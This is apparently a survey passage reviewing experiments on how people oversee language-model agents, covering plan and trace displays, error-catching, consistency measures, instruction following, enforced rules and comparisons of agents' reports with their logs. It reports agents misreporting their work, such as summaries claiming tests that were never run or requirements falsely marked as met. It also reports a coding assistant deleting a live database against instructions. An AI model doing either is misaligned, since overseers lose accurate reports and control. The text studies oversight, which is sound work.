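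Researchers would have to measure in the same experiment what people understand, how confident they are and which mistakes they catch to separate these causes. The 2012 music experiment measured understanding and confidence, and found that people can become more confident without understanding more. But the gain in confidence came from using the recommender, so the result doesn't show that an explanation would have the same effect.

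People also infer things that an explanation doesn't say. All the participants in the 2013 music experiment had a complete list of the features the recommender used, but each of them at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman read the list several times and then asked whether the program considered the lyrics. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations that compensate for each other to prevent such false inferences. A test of this idea would also need to check for overload, because two explanations are more to read than one.

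## Experiments on agents that show their plans and steps

The systems in the previous experiments made one decision at a time. A language-model agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Because the agent works in ordinary language, it can also describe each step to the user. Researchers have begun to test whether these descriptions help people catch and correct its mistakes or only make them feel better informed.

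### What an agent can show

Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research, operates a web browser for its user. Researchers asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. An agent doing this job could show its user five things:

| Display | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the work starts | Find the pass prices, find the ticket prices, compare the totals |
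| Trace | During the work | "Opened the ticket page", with a screenshot |
| Reasons | Next to each step | The ticket page should list the price for each age |
| Request for approval | Before a consequential action | "Buy the passes?" |
| Summary | At the end | The saving and how the agent calculated it |

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews nine agents, adds that designers can choose whether the agent keeps this history for users to look at later.

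Many agents combine these displays with some user control. Magentic-UI users can edit the plan, take over the browser and refuse an action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview, a confirmation step or explicit approval for most high-impact actions. An experiment that adds a display and a control together can't show which one caused an effect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their logs to examine whether such displays are accurate.

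### Feeling informed

*When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026) describes an experiment in which 72 people each did three short tasks with a shopping assistant in a chat window. In some tasks the assistant only recommended a product, and the person did the clicking. In others it put the product in the cart, applied any coupon, chose the shipping and went to the checkout page, and the person could undo or change its choices. About half the people saw only brief statements of what the assistant was doing. The rest also saw a preview of its actions and a short reason for them, such as the product's price or delivery time.

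People who saw the preview and reasons rated the assistant about one point more transparent. They also trusted it more and felt less uneasy about delegating to it. The preview changed how people reacted when the assistant acted by itself:

| Change when the assistant acts instead of recommending | Brief statements only | Preview and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.35 | +0.62 |
| Feeling of control | −0.61 | +0.11 |

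The second column adds the extra effect of the preview when the assistant acts. For trust, the sum is −0.345 + 0.960 = 0.615. People trusted the assistant less when it acted without the preview, but more when it acted with the preview.

The size of these changes is hard to judge. The paper describes five-point scales but reports an average transparency rating of 5.18 for the preview group, which is above the maximum of 5. The researchers also excluded four people who failed a check on whether they had perceived the two versions as intended. If those people hadn't noticed the preview, excluding them would make its effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

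Giving people more control over an agent's work may not make the agent seem more predictable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people with an agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The groups did not differ significantly in how understandable and predictable they found the agent, and the average rating was 3.3 out of 5. Everyone saw the plan, so the experiment does not compare showing a plan with hiding it.

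### Trust in good and bad plans

He and colleagues also tested whether people could tell a good plan from a bad one. Their agent ran on GPT-3.5 and worked with simulated banks and booking services. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was sound. After showing each participant a plan, they asked whether the person trusted it to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

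These are the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions:

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
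| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the plans at similar rates, although the plans' results ranged from nearly always right to always wrong. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. Most people trusted this plan even though a tutorial had explained that each step should contain a single action.

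The measure of calibrated trust has a weakness, because it depends on the plan rather than the result. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent usually got the right result, so many people who trusted the plan were right about the outcome. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so someone who trusted the plan counted as well calibrated but probably still got the wrong trip.

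Across the experiment, only two-thirds of the highest-rated plans led to a correct result. A user who reads an agent's plan therefore learns what the agent is supposed to do, but needs to know more to predict what it will do.

People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust matched the results slightly less well (a correlation of −0.20). People who thought a task was risky trusted the agent's plan less, but their trust in the result was no better calibrated than other people's.

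### Catching mistakes

People became more doubtful after watching the agent carry out the currency plan. Among those who could not change anything, 11% had distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the result. The rest still trusted the result, although it was missing one of the two exchanges.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study used Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

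In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and checked them using the standard trace, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. Ten of the 12 answers to the aquarium question were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three of those six people noticed. In another task, the agent had to put a pizza in an online cart. One person read in the trace that the agent had added three items and believed this, but the cart contained only two.

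People complained that the trace was long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a written explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots that support it.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements for a correct answer and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

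People looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as a correct judgement for some tasks.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
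| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed logical or reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price, and a flowchart leaves out the details that would reveal this. Others accepted wrong answers because the display contained supporting evidence, although they hadn't looked through all of it.

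In the third study, the researchers tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size |
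|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when people rightly accepted an answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much individual results vary, with a correction for small samples. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

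People found errors faster with the new interface, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Overall accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface.

The new interface also made people's confidence less informative. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a reason to check again. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident. The ticks may have contributed to this, because the interface ticked a requirement when the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was wrong.

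With only 12 people, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

### Correcting mistakes

Noticing a mistake did not always lead people to the right answer. None of the three people who noticed that the aquarium's youth price was an estimate found the right answer. Two others realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, but the agent failed to provide the resident price when they asked for it.

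In He and colleagues' experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit the agent's plans changed at least one. Editing helped a little with the currency task, where correct results rose from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that had no errors. On the alarm task, editing lowered correct results from 95% to 75% when the agent acted automatically, and from 89% to 82% when people could change its actions.

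Letting people approve or change each action was most useful for the trip to Japan. Correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could. More than three-quarters of the people given this control still ended up with the wrong itinerary, though they could have corrected the agent's choice when it appeared. Across all six tasks, the four groups averaged between 47% and 56% correct results, and the differences were not significant.

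Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, also found that people struggle to correct an agent while it is running. They compared four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The method more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected those actions once visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based methods, but people's success at intervening did not improve as much. Participants' comments suggested that, besides being able to intervene, they had to recognise when a risky moment called for their judgement.

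In the shopping experiment, the odds of a person reversing one of the assistant's choices were about three times as high when the assistant acted as when it only recommended. The preview and reasons had no significant effect on these odds (odds ratio 0.92, where 1 means no difference). The researchers counted reversals whether or not the assistant had made a mistake, so some may have been changes of mind. Still, a display can raise trust considerably without significantly changing how often people overrule the agent.

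Some controls also offer too few options. Magentic-UI's approval prompts let users only accept or refuse, but several wanted to propose an alternative. Others wanted to go back to the step where an error occurred, fix it and let the agent continue from there.

### Time and attention

When the shopping assistant acted for people, it saved them about 26 seconds on a task that took roughly three minutes. The preview added no significant time. People who saw it looked at the chat for almost five seconds longer, but after the assistant had acted, they looked at the cart or the controls about a third of a second sooner.

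When the assistant acted, people with the preview also looked back and forth between the chat and the controls about 30% less often. The researchers suggest that the preview made checking more efficient. The drop could also mean that people checked less. The researchers didn't measure how many mistakes people caught, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

More involvement usually requires more effort from users. He and colleagues found that people who took part in both planning and execution reported a higher mental load. They also took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected half hour.

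Watching an agent live is also demanding. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on manipulative websites, using a common layout that shows the agent's written plan next to its actions on the screen. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, eight of the 12 people wanted to do other work while the agent ran and check the result afterwards. They then faced a long trace of events they hadn't seen. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes arranging an agent's actions by goal instead of by time, and letting users step in when the agent changes how it is pursuing a goal. This resembles the specification display, which also starts from what the user wanted. That display led to the most accurate judgements in the second study, but people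 took longer with it and consulted the original trace more often, because they found it hard to relate the checklist to what the agent had done.

### Why the results differ

Results on trust differed across the experiments. Showing a preview raised trust in the shopping study, taking part in planning and execution had no significant effect on it in He and colleagues' study, and Chen and colleagues found that it depended on the context. The shopping study varied what the assistant displayed and always let people undo its actions, while He and colleagues showed everyone the plan and varied what people could do about it. The first two results are compatible if trust depends more on the explanation people receive than on the control they have, but no experiment here tested both in the same task.

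The results on plans are harder to reconcile. Methods based on plans were associated with fewer problematic actions in Chen and colleagues' study, while editing lowered the average quality of plans in He and colleagues' study. The grading in the second study may partly explain the difference. Plans were graded against a strict format, so an edit that removed one detail lowered the grade even if the agent could have managed without it. But the grading can't be the whole explanation, because editing also led to more wrong results in the alarm task. The plan for that task was already correct, so edits couldn't improve it.

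These experiments give little evidence on whether higher stakes make people more careful. In He and colleagues' study, all three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had sound ones, so the effects of risk and of plan quality can't be separated.

Cheng and colleagues at Apple had twenty people give instructions to what looked like a web agent, while a researcher secretly did the work and sometimes made errors or took risky actions. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026), people wanted more control over actions with real consequences, such as purchases and messages to other people. On unfamiliar websites, they wanted explanations and pauses even if little was at stake. Their trust fell quickly when the agent made an assumption without telling them.

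People do not always prefer the display that helps them. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people rated the full trace as the best display for checking an answer because of its detail. But in the first study, people with the same trace had failed to notice that some prices were estimates and some items weren't in the cart.

A person can feel informed after reading a sensible reason for each step and still miss an error. To catch the aquarium error, people had to notice that the agent had never found a price, which a list of completed steps doesn't make obvious. People in the second and third studies valued the list of assumptions for this reason, and some used it to find errors. They also said they couldn't tell whether the agent had overlooked a better source.

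### How far the results apply

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, half the answers were wrong and the researchers told people to check them. Everyday users get no such instruction and may see far fewer mistakes, so they would probably check less carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found, in interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, that users could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it as it happened. The paper also describes an experiment in which the agent does the work correctly, introduces a plausible but hidden defect, or introduces a plausible defect that causes a visible failure. Evidence about visible failures may not apply well to hidden defects, since a user who sees an error message already knows something is wrong.

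The participants also differed from ordinary users. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested technology workers who had used agents before and may be better than most people at finding errors. The study by He and colleagues recruited people online and paid them a bonus of £0.05 for each sound plan and each correct result. They had less reason to read the plan than someone paying a real $12,000 credit card bill.

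All these sessions were short. The shopping tasks took two to four minutes each, and people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study had about five minutes per answer. Several participants in their first study expected to learn with practice where the agent tends to fail, so they could focus their checking there. Practice could also make people careless about approvals, but only studies of real use can show whether it does.

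These experiments also used models that OpenAI has since replaced: GPT-3.5 in the study by He and colleagues, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the second and third Magentic-UI studies. A newer agent would probably have made both currency exchanges. But it would still have to guess whether the family lived in Washington State unless somebody told it, and a user used to correct answers might be less likely to notice the guess.

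## Tests of how consistently agents act and keep to written rules

The people in these experiments judged one run of an agent at a time. Someone who gives an agent the same job every week also needs to know whether it will do the job the same way each time and keep to the limits they wrote down.

### Why the same request can lead to different actions

A language model writes its output in small pieces. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. If searching the mail and opening the calendar are about equally probable first steps, an agent may do one in the first run and the other in the next, and each later step builds on that choice.

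A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable piece, but runs can still differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding and server load. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its last digit. Standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), but 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the sums. A difference this small affects the choice only when two pieces are almost equally probable, but this will happen at some of the steps when an agent takes dozens of them.

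Agents can also act inconsistently for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The user controls one of these, the wording of the request, but not whether a website moves a button, a tool returns dates in a new format, or the provider replaces the model with a newer one.

### The chance that every run succeeds

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent (the result of one doesn't affect the others), the probability that all k runs succeed is p^k. An agent that files a weekly expense report correctly nine times in ten therefore has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of going eight weeks without a mistake. Since an agent with a 90% success rate would succeed eight times in a row this often, such a streak is weak evidence that an agent is more reliable than that.

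Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, turned this idea into a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Their agents handled customer service for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. A second language model played the customer, and the agent had a policy document to follow and tools for changing orders and bookings. At the end, a program compared the database with the only correct result. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

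C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If six of a task's eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.54. The benchmark then averages this score over all tasks.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance and all runs had been independent, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured figure is much higher because tasks differ in difficulty, and GPT-4o must have solved some nearly every time and others hardly ever.

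An average success rate is hard for a user to apply because agents with the same average can fail in different ways. One agent with a 90% average might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth, so its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) is 0.90. Another might fail one time in ten on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.43. The same average is more useful when the failures follow a pattern, as with the self-driving systems in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*.

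Repeated runs of a single task may not be independent either, because an outage or a new version of the model affects every run that week. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) assumes that runs are independent once each problem's own success rate is taken into account, and its checks found no evidence against this. But all its runs came from one batch job and had no meaningful order in time, so the checks could not show whether runs made close together are more alike than runs made months apart. A user's record of past successes is therefore most useful while the model and the websites stay the same.

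### How consistent agents were in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of attempts that succeeded:

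| Successes in five attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, the agents' average scores ran from 0.55 to 0.87. The table makes it possible to translate these. A score of 0.87 means that the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 means that it did so on 47% to 70%. (An early version of the study reported lower scores because its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The team has since corrected it.)

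The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, because it failed so regularly. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that its own measure likewise counts an agent that always fails in the same way as perfectly consistent. It adds that an agent can repeat itself exactly on one task and still approach different tasks in unrelated ways. Watching such an agent book a train may not help a user predict how it will book a hotel.

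Accuracy rose considerably over the two years of releases, while overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more in which one they use.

The agents' steps varied as well as their results. All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order. Yagubyan (2026) looked at the steps more closely in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, giving six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 19 office tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, a common default.

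When agents ran the same task twice, the tools they used and the order in which they used them had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they passed to those tools, such as search terms, dates and the text of messages, had an average similarity of 0.69. The similarity of these details averaged 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clearly specified ones. The choice of model made no significant difference to how similar the details were. A user who wants an agent to act the same way each time may therefore gain more from a precise request than from a different model.

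Models succeeded 90% of the time on tasks where they kept to nearly the same sequence of tools, compared with 61% on other tasks. Variation in the details had no significant link with success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. But the scoring only checked whether important details, such as a recipient or a date, fitted an expected pattern. Two emails to the right person could both count as correct even if they differed in tone or in what they promised, which might matter a great deal to the user.

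Newer models still sometimes reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026), agents analysed simulated financial data and reached a positive or negative conclusion. With three current models, all three runs on the same data agreed for 70% to 85% of the samples, depending on the model and the data. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, all three runs agreed for 45% of the samples that contained no real effect and 15% of those with a weak one, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses. The models' percentages are rough because each is based on only 20 samples.

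An average success rate can hide how much an agent's results on the same task vary between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reran its whole set of tasks three times with two models, and their overall success rates had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. Over many tasks, unlucky failures and lucky successes largely cancel out. A developer can therefore know an agent's success rate quite precisely while a user with one task can't tell whether the agent will succeed.

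Users would benefit if agents could tell them which results to doubt. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, then calculated how often it was more confident about a success than about a failure. Guessing would give 50%, and the agents ranged from 54% to 75%. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than earlier ones did, but their ratings are much less helpful for deciding which of ten bookings to check.

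### Rewording the request

To test the effect of wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that kept the meaning but imitated hurried typing. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy.

The agents coped better with changes to their tools. Most kept over 90% of their accuracy when the researchers renamed fields, changed "14:00" to "2:00 PM" and wrapped the data in an extra layer. Most also did so when one tool call in five could return an error. These disturbances are mild compared with a redesigned website, and the researchers acknowledge that the tests cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

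Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to only a few valid actions, whereas an agent searching the web can take a different series of steps and never return to the original one. The scores may also understate the effect of rewording because they compare average accuracy. If rewording made an agent start failing ten tasks and solving ten others, the agent would appear unaffected.

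### Rules an agent follows and rules that software enforces

People can set a rule for a language-model agent in two ways. They can write it in text that the model reads, such as the system prompt or a project instruction file, which tells a coding agent how to work on a particular project. They can also build it into the software between the model and the outside world, for example as a spending cap, a required approval, or an allow-list, which names the only websites or tools the agent may use.

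Take a limit of $200 on groceries. If the limit is in the system prompt, the model reads it along with everything else and usually chooses actions that respect it. If the limit is in the payment software, the sequence is different:

1. The model proposes a payment of $230.
2. The software compares the amount with what remains of the $200.
3. It refuses the payment and returns an error to the model.

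The model's output can't change the second step, so the payment fails whether the model misread the limit, forgot it or followed an instruction hidden in a web page.

τ-bench contains rules of both kinds. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the booking software returns an error. The policy document also sets out how many free bags each type of customer may check, but the software accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Another rule requires the customer's confirmation before a return. An agent can skip this and still pass the test, because the final database is the same.

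In the early 2000s, before agents were built on language models, computer scientists argued for governing autonomous agents with explicit, enforced policies. A policy could tighten or loosen what an agent was allowed to do without changes to its code, and it would hold even if the agent didn't cooperate. Because the policies were written in a formal language, a program could check them for conflicts before they took effect. A policy could also require an agent to report its progress or respond to a person's commands, which the researchers thought people would need before they trusted agents with serious work.

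This was an argument about design, not a finding about users, but it suits language-model agents well because a policy outside the model can be checked with the same kinds of proof as any other set of explicit rules.

### How well agents keep to written instructions

A rule in the prompt is cheaper to write than a rule in software and can cover matters that software can't check, so most users depend on instructions. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured what happens as instructions accumulate. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simple rules, such as a range for the word count, a required first word, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. This table shows how many essays broke none of them:

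| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no model produced a single perfect essay.

Some decline is inevitable because each extra rule is another chance to fail, but Sonnet 5's decline was much steeper than that alone would produce. If it had broken each rule independently and at the same rate throughout, its 94% at 10 rules would have become about 77% at 40 and 60% at 80. Adding rules therefore made the existing ones harder to keep, perhaps partly because the rules competed, as every required word had to fit within the same word count.

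The test was strict, since an essay that broke one rule out of 80 counted the same as one that broke them all. It also tested writing rather than actions. Every essay had to satisfy the whole list, whereas a company's rules for an agent rarely all apply at once. The result is most relevant to people who keep adding lines to an instruction file and assume the old ones still work as well as before.

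Eliav tested rules written with headings and bullets, as plain text, as prose and in tables, and no format was reliably best. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Advice on arranging rules that works for one model can therefore fail after the provider switches to another.

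*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews research showing that models follow instructions less well as the input and the answer get longer, as a conversation goes on, and when they are doing a second task at the same time. One test it describes checks whether models still follow requests about style, language and format over a 50-turn conversation. An agent's long jobs combine several of these conditions, because each web page or file it opens adds to the input.

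It is less clear how quickly compliance with instructions declines in practice. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) traces one popular claim, that compliance collapses between the fifth and twentieth turns, to an illustrative example in a blog. It also cites evidence that models don't reliably put higher-ranking instructions first, and may give more weight to text that claims authority or expertise. Writing "this rule overrides all others" therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow that rule over the others.

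Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents followed rules about actions by having GPT-4o check their records for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. The share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% for the weakest agent to 99% for the best, and the newest models broke the fewest rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The agents may have done so much better than in Eliav's tests because these rules, unlike Eliav's, were few and important. But GPT-4o may also have missed some violations or reported false ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep violations out of their overall reliability score because a good average could hide rare but serious ones. They mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

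### A learned judge in place of a rule

Someone has to write the rules that are enforced, so Maes and Kozierok's objection to rule-based mail agents applies here too. An agent that plans a trip may need a passport number, a calendar, a home address and a card number within a minute, and next time different tools will require different information. Approving each item leaves the user doing much of the work, while general permission at the start has to be given before anyone knows what the agent will need.

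In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues propose software that learns to answer permission requests for the user. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant, which asked whether it could share particular data with particular tools. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

The learned judge has two parts. The first uses collaborative filtering to predict a person's answers from those of similar people. The second is a language model whose input is the person's past answers, age group, education, and views on privacy and AI, along with the first part's most confident predictions. Its output is a decision on whether to grant the request and a confidence level for that decision.

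The judge matched the person's own answer 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Software that granted every request would have matched people's answers 69% of the time, but it would have blocked none of the requests they refused. The judge scored 66.9% with no past answers to learn from, and 77.7% with answers about one to four earlier tasks.

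The judge can also decide only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user, much as Maes and Kozierok's agent acted alone only when its confidence was above a "do-it" threshold. With a strict threshold, the judge was right on 94.4% of the requests it decided but left 74.1% of requests to the user.

These figures cover only requests that people had answered with "always" or "never", about 45% of the total. For the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again, so the results don't show how well the judge would do on the decisions that people were least willing to hand over.

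A judge that accurately predicts people's answers can still fail to protect them, because it will overshare whenever they would. Participants often agreed to share data that a task didn't need. When the assistant presented unnecessary data and they thought it was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

The judge's accuracy varied between people and between types of data. It made no mistakes for about 13% of people, but was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. It did very well on hobbies and fitness goals, but was least reliable for some of the data that people have most reason to protect. It got 59% of decisions about payment details right, and most of its errors there were refusals of requests that the user would have allowed.

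Even when the learned judge works well for a user, it is less predictable than a written rule. With the rule "never share my passport number with a shopping site", the user knows the answer to every such request in advance. The learned judge has no list of rules the user can read. Its answer may depend on how the agent phrased the request and on what strangers with similar habits chose, and it may change as the user answers more questions. If it shares the passport number, the user can overrule it next time but can't take the number back.

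A system could use both, with fixed rules for cases where a mistake would be serious and the judge for film preferences and calendar entries. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving out the types of data on which people disagree most, such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, and asking the user about those. They tested only the predictions, and leave the software that would enforce them to others.

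### What enforced rules make predictable

An enforced rule lets a user predict some things about an agent even if its behaviour varies from run to run:

| Enforced rule | What the user can predict | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending cap of $200 | The agent will not spend more than $200 | What it buys, and whether anyone wanted it |
| Allow-list of three shops | It will not order from a fourth | Which shop and which product it chooses |
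| Approval before any email | No email leaves without a click | What the draft says, and whether the user reads it |
| Read-only access to files | The files will stay as they are | Which files it reads and what it concludes from them |

Each prediction holds only if the rule covers every way to reach the same result. A cap of $200 per purchase does not stop two purchases of $150. Software that blocks an agent from deleting a file must also stop it from replacing the file's contents with a blank page.

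Enforced rules are also better at preventing actions than at ensuring good ones. A spending cap can't make an agent remember to buy milk, and an agent that reaches a limit may give up or try something the user didn't expect. Software can check actions that involve specific details, such as an amount, an address or a file name. The airline could have programmed its baggage allowances, since the customer's membership and cabin class are already in its database. But no software can check whether a hotel is one the user's mother would like, so for that request the user depends on how the model interprets the instruction each time.

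## Comparisons of agents' reports with their logs

In a language-model agent, the same model chooses the actions and writes the plan beforehand, the comments along the way and the summary at the end. The summary may be all the user reads. A thermostat's display, by contrast, shows a sensor reading because an engineer designed it to. Lee and See's account of trust was about displays like this, which designers can make more accurate or easier to read.

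Researchers compare agents' reports with their logs to find out whether the reports are accurate. Most of this research is about coding agents, because some programmers publish full records of their sessions.

### Plan, log and report

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (September 2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and the report it gave the user in its final message.

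To compare these records, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading a file, writing to a file or running a command. They then calculated three measures, where P, L and R are the sequences of steps in the plan, log and report:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

omission = 1 − (number of log entries that the report refers to) / |L|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

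|P| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, even if other steps come in between.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a program and run its tests. It makes two edits but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the program and ran the tests:

| Record | Steps |
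|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, run |
| Log | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | write, run |

Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The claim about editing matches one of the five log entries and the claim about testing matches none, so omission is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The plan contains both reported steps but the log contains only one, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5. A positive repair figure means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

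### What reports leave out

Average omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is due to the reports' brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions. An agent that summed up eight edits in one sentence would be credited with reporting only one. The measure also ignored anything the agent had told the user before its final message.

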